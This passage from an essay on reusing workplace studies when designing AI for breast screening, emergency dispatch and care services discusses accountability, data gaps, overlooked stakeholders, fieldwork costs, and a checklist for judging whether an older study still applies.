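Procter's team hope to avoid repeating fieldwork by turning findings into design patterns. Another approach is to compare many studies and identify the problems that recur. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) starts with an English organisation that was introducing machine learning into a programme to prevent falls among older people. The lead author observed the project for over 100 hours and held 53 interviews. The team then reviewed 22 long-term studies of similar tools and ran five workshops with 15 practitioners.

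The result is a list of 11 problems. In one, the tool's input data change, as when a hospital altered the sensitivity of a blood test while installing a system to detect deteriorating patients. In another, the output does not reach the person making the decision. One hospital's system generated medical histories, but the overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them, so clinicians rarely saw any.

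Some of these problems appear in very different settings. People in the falls programme tried to use the factors behind a prediction to choose care services, then found that no one could change those factors. Clinicians in the American heart-pump study had made much the same mistake. This is fairly good evidence that the same kinds of problem carry over between settings. The list of problems may be incomplete, though, because long-term studies seldom cover projects that collapse in their first month.

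The causes and remedies are more local. A hospital can use the list to decide what to look for on a short visit to its own department. If a practice affects one case in 20, an observer who watches 60 cases has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Senior radiologists told Zając and colleagues that they interpret a chest X-ray in one or two minutes, so 60 cases might take a morning. Two mornings with different radiologists would be better, since one person's habits can be mistaken for the department's. If observations from the visit contradict the borrowed study on a point that matters to a requirement, the hospital needs its own fieldwork.

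### Findings from film and paper

Much of the best-known material on AI in breast screening dates from when radiologists read films on a viewer and wrote on paper forms. Procter and colleagues expected readers to object to this. They chose their cases from about 20 years of studies, and argue that staff still reason in the same way about how to show that they decided properly, whatever equipment they use. They borrow Harvey Sacks's remark that people had to make the telephone feel at home in a world that "has whatever organisation it already has".

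They also call it self-evident that accountability remains a constant concern in healthcare. This is hard to dispute, but it is too general for any new equipment to disprove. Developers need to know which findings still hold, and later studies of digital reading help check several of them.

| Finding from film and paper | Later evidence | Use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Readers write for a particular colleague | French and Kenyan radiologists tailored their digital reports too | Yes |
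| Readers form their own theories of how the software behaves | British reporters did this with speech recognition | Yes |
| An unmarked image reassures readers | French radiologists described it, but the Swedish MASAI trial found no rise in missed cancers | As a risk to test for |
| Prompts add work | The old software averaged two per case, and newer systems can mark far fewer | Count the marks first |
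| Marks near the edge are often artefacts | Digital images don't have the same blemishes as film | No |
| The second reader sees the first reader's comment | A digital system can show it or hide it | Check the local system |

The findings about how people explain decisions to each other have lasted better than the findings about what the software got wrong, which supports Procter and colleagues' defence, within limits. Old studies also contain no evidence about arrangements introduced after their fieldwork. In the British trial, no score determined whether a mammogram got one reader or two, so the notes can't show how radiologists read when they know software has already sorted the images.

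### Can software question a caller?

Newer studies can become outdated too. The Welsh dispatch staff wanted AI only in the early steps of their work, partly because they did not believe an algorithm could question a caller in real time. After a road accident, a clinician might ask how far away the cyclist landed or whether the van has a dent, to judge how badly the patient may be hurt. Staff described this to Wilson and colleagues as evaluating the "whole picture".

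American emergency services already use AI on the phone. Seattle's fire department has run it on every 911 medical call since December 2023 (Constantin, *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*, 2026). In Virginia, AI may now answer non-emergency calls to the Norfolk police (WHRO, *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?*, 2026). A dispatch centre in Massachusetts is phasing in a multilingual AI system for non-emergency calls (Firehouse, *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026).

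Emergency calls are a more limited case. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) explains that New Orleans uses AI only to screen some duplicate reports of crashes when no human call-taker is free. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, a figure that combines daily use with interest. The 740 professionals who responded wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcription and translation.

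Software can therefore hold a phone conversation with a member of the public and follow a live medical call, so the Welsh staff's belief no longer holds for AI in general. A service could test the narrower question of whether software would ask about the dent in the van by having actors play callers and clinicians judge the software's questions. Good questions alone wouldn't prove that patients benefit, just as accuracy didn't in the cardiac arrest trial.

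### Who has to answer for the decision

One way to sort the reasons in an older study is to ask whether staff would still want the requirement if the software were as good as the best colleague in the department. The table shows the answers for the dispatch desk.

| Reason for keeping AI out of later steps | What it rests on | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Software can't question a caller | A supposed limit of AI | A test with simulated calls |
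| Its explanations would be wordy and hard to challenge | A supposed limit of AI | Staff questioning a current system about old calls |
| Only people know which team has faulty equipment | Missing data | An easy way to record it, or software that listens to the shift handover |
| A clinician can't oversee a suggestion without reviewing the call | Who must answer for the decision | A new decision about who is responsible |

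Staff told Wilson and colleagues that human oversight of a suggestion to send a team would be meaningful only if the human had reviewed the information from the scene. At the very least, the software would have to show its reasoning and evidence, and correctly identify who supplied that evidence, such as the patient, a bystander or a paramedic. A better model would provide this more easily, but the clinician would still need it.

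Procter and colleagues give both kinds of reason for doubting that an AI system could take the other person's place in natural accountability. One is about ability, since software would have to adapt its explanation to the listener. This reason is weaker now that language models can rephrase an answer as often as a user asks. The other is about standing. Unlike software, a pathologist who explains a report badly has to face the same colleagues next week and may have to defend the report in court.

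Fluent answers can also make guesses harder to recognise. The radiologists in the British trial knew they had to guess why the software had marked something, but a radiologist who gets a confident explanation from a language model may not realise that it could be a guess too. This makes it more important that the radiologist can check the explanation against the image or the record.

Responsibility can also shift, as it did under the MASAI rule for assigning readers, but not through a software update alone. A hospital reusing an older study should check who is responsible now.

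### The pull of present practice

Fieldworkers describe how people work now, so requirements drawn from their notes tend to preserve current practice. Procter's team want AI to fit into routines almost unnoticed, which makes sense if the routine is good. Staff are also likely to defend the steps they do well, and observers can't record steps that don't exist yet.

At the Welsh desk, for example, staff choose which calls to open because two people can't listen to nearly 2,000 calls a day. Assuming an average call lasts five minutes, that is about 167 hours of speech a day, or about seven calls at once around the clock. Software could process all of it. A service designed around that capability might remove the step of choosing calls, which Wilson and colleagues decided to support. The staff's reluctance to have AI suggest dispatches and the cost of combining the data were sound reasons to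 start with that step, but both could change in a few years.

Breast screening has already gone through such a change. Procter's team judged that the old software couldn't replace the first reader, but in ScreenTrustCAD newer AI replaced one of two readers, with good results. The software had improved greatly in between, so the earlier judgement may have been right at the time. But researchers had to try a different division of labour to find out whether it would work well, because watching double reading alone couldn't show them.

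Workshops on future practice cost less than trials and can come earlier. In *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI*, Schilder, Keyser and colleagues brought together 17 people in the Netherlands, including radiologists, innovators and patient representatives. Participants imagined radiology in 2040, assuming that hospitals had already adopted AI so that the discussion wouldn't get stuck on present obstacles. One group described an AI "copilot" in every department. Others imagined scanning people on a bus or in a shopping-centre clinic, and screening for early signs of Alzheimer's disease.

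The participants imagined bold changes in where scanning would happen but were cautious about changing who would be in charge. They expected AI to make fewer mistakes than radiologists, yet still wanted the doctor to carry the final responsibility and not "hide behind" the output. This may be a lasting value, or they may have assumed that today's arrangements would still hold in 2040, and one workshop with 17 people can't show which. Participants also disagreed about explanations. A patient representative wanted the Alzheimer's model to explain its conclusions, while a researcher said that software for detecting tumours needn't explain a mark, because a person checks the marked spot anyway.

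Prototypes can also help staff think beyond present practice. The Danish and Kenyan radiologists, for example, suggested a report checker, which their prototype didn't have. To use these findings in a redesign, a team can write down what each existing step does for the people who depend on it. The first reader's notes, for instance, save the second reader effort. The team can then remove a step if something else does its job. It can also have a fieldworker present when staff first try the new arrangement.

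### Whose work nobody watched

Studies of AI mostly follow the people who will look at its output. The design study in Denmark and Kenya included only radiologists, so the doctors who order X-rays couldn't say whether extra flags would lead them to order unnecessary scans. In Wales, Wilson and colleagues learned from managers and desk staff why call-takers' flags had failed. The call-takers might have explained the failure differently. They also write the text that the proposed score would use.

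Reinmund and colleagues list extra work as one of their 11 problems, and this work often falls on people with little say in the design. In one study, care workers had to collect and enter large amounts of data so that a tool could run. For their own fieldwork, Reinmund and colleagues interviewed data scientists, project managers, consultants and service administrators, but their account doesn't mention interviews with the older people whose falls the programme was meant to prevent.

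Patients are the easiest to leave out because they are seldom present, and they notice different things. In the Dutch workshop, the need for a human radiologist came up in the groups that included a patient representative. In Seattle, the fire department began analysing emergency calls without telling the public or going through the review that the city's surveillance ordinance provides for. Observers in the dispatch room could not have learned what callers thought of this, because callers didn't know about it.

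A hospital that reuses a study can fill some of these gaps with a little fieldwork. It could spend one visit with whoever enters the data and another with whoever passes on the result, then follow a few consenting patients from the scan to the appointment where they get their results.

### What fieldwork costs

Wilson and colleagues accept that studying the work is expensive for a developer, but argue that it is probably worthwhile because the resulting system is more likely to be useful. Their roughly 72 hours of observation would take 36 working days if each two-hour session took a day including the notes, and the discussions would add about seven. At an assumed £400 a day, that is roughly £17,000, excluding time spent on approvals and analysis.

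The study pays for itself if

*d* × *L* > *C*

where *d* is how much it reduces the chance of a failed deployment, *L* is the cost of such a failure and *C* is the cost of the study. If a failure would waste £500,000, a study costing £17,000 has to reduce the chance by only about 3.4 percentage points. If a small clinic would lose £20,000, the reduction would have to be 85 points, so the clinic should borrow a study and make a short visit.

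Nobody knows *d*, because researchers haven't compared enough systems built with and without fieldwork. Failure is common. Zając and colleagues cite one review that judged none of 62 AI models for detecting COVID-19 on scans clinically useful, and another that found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 approved radiology products. Some of those products may work well, and fieldwork wouldn't have fixed a model trained on poor data. But fieldwork might have stopped a few projects before anyone paid for them.

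### Can an existing study be reused?

1. Does it cover the same type of clinic, with a similar mix of patients and a similar workload? If not, don't reuse its thresholds or its account of how seriously staff take the software.
2. Did the researchers watch the work or only ask about it? Interviews are a weaker basis for requirements about timing or layout.
3. Which findings depend on equipment that the hospital no longer has? Cross them out and keep the rest.
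4. Does a requirement assume that AI can't do something? Try it on a current system before copying the requirement.
5. Who had to answer for the decision in the study, and is it the same person here?
6. Whose work is missing? Visit those people first.
7. Has anyone on the staff read the study and recognised their own work in it? Ask them for a recent case that doesn't fit.
8. Can someone who has read it predict what staff will do with the next 60 cases? If the predictions fail on a point that a requirement relies on, the hospital needs its own study.
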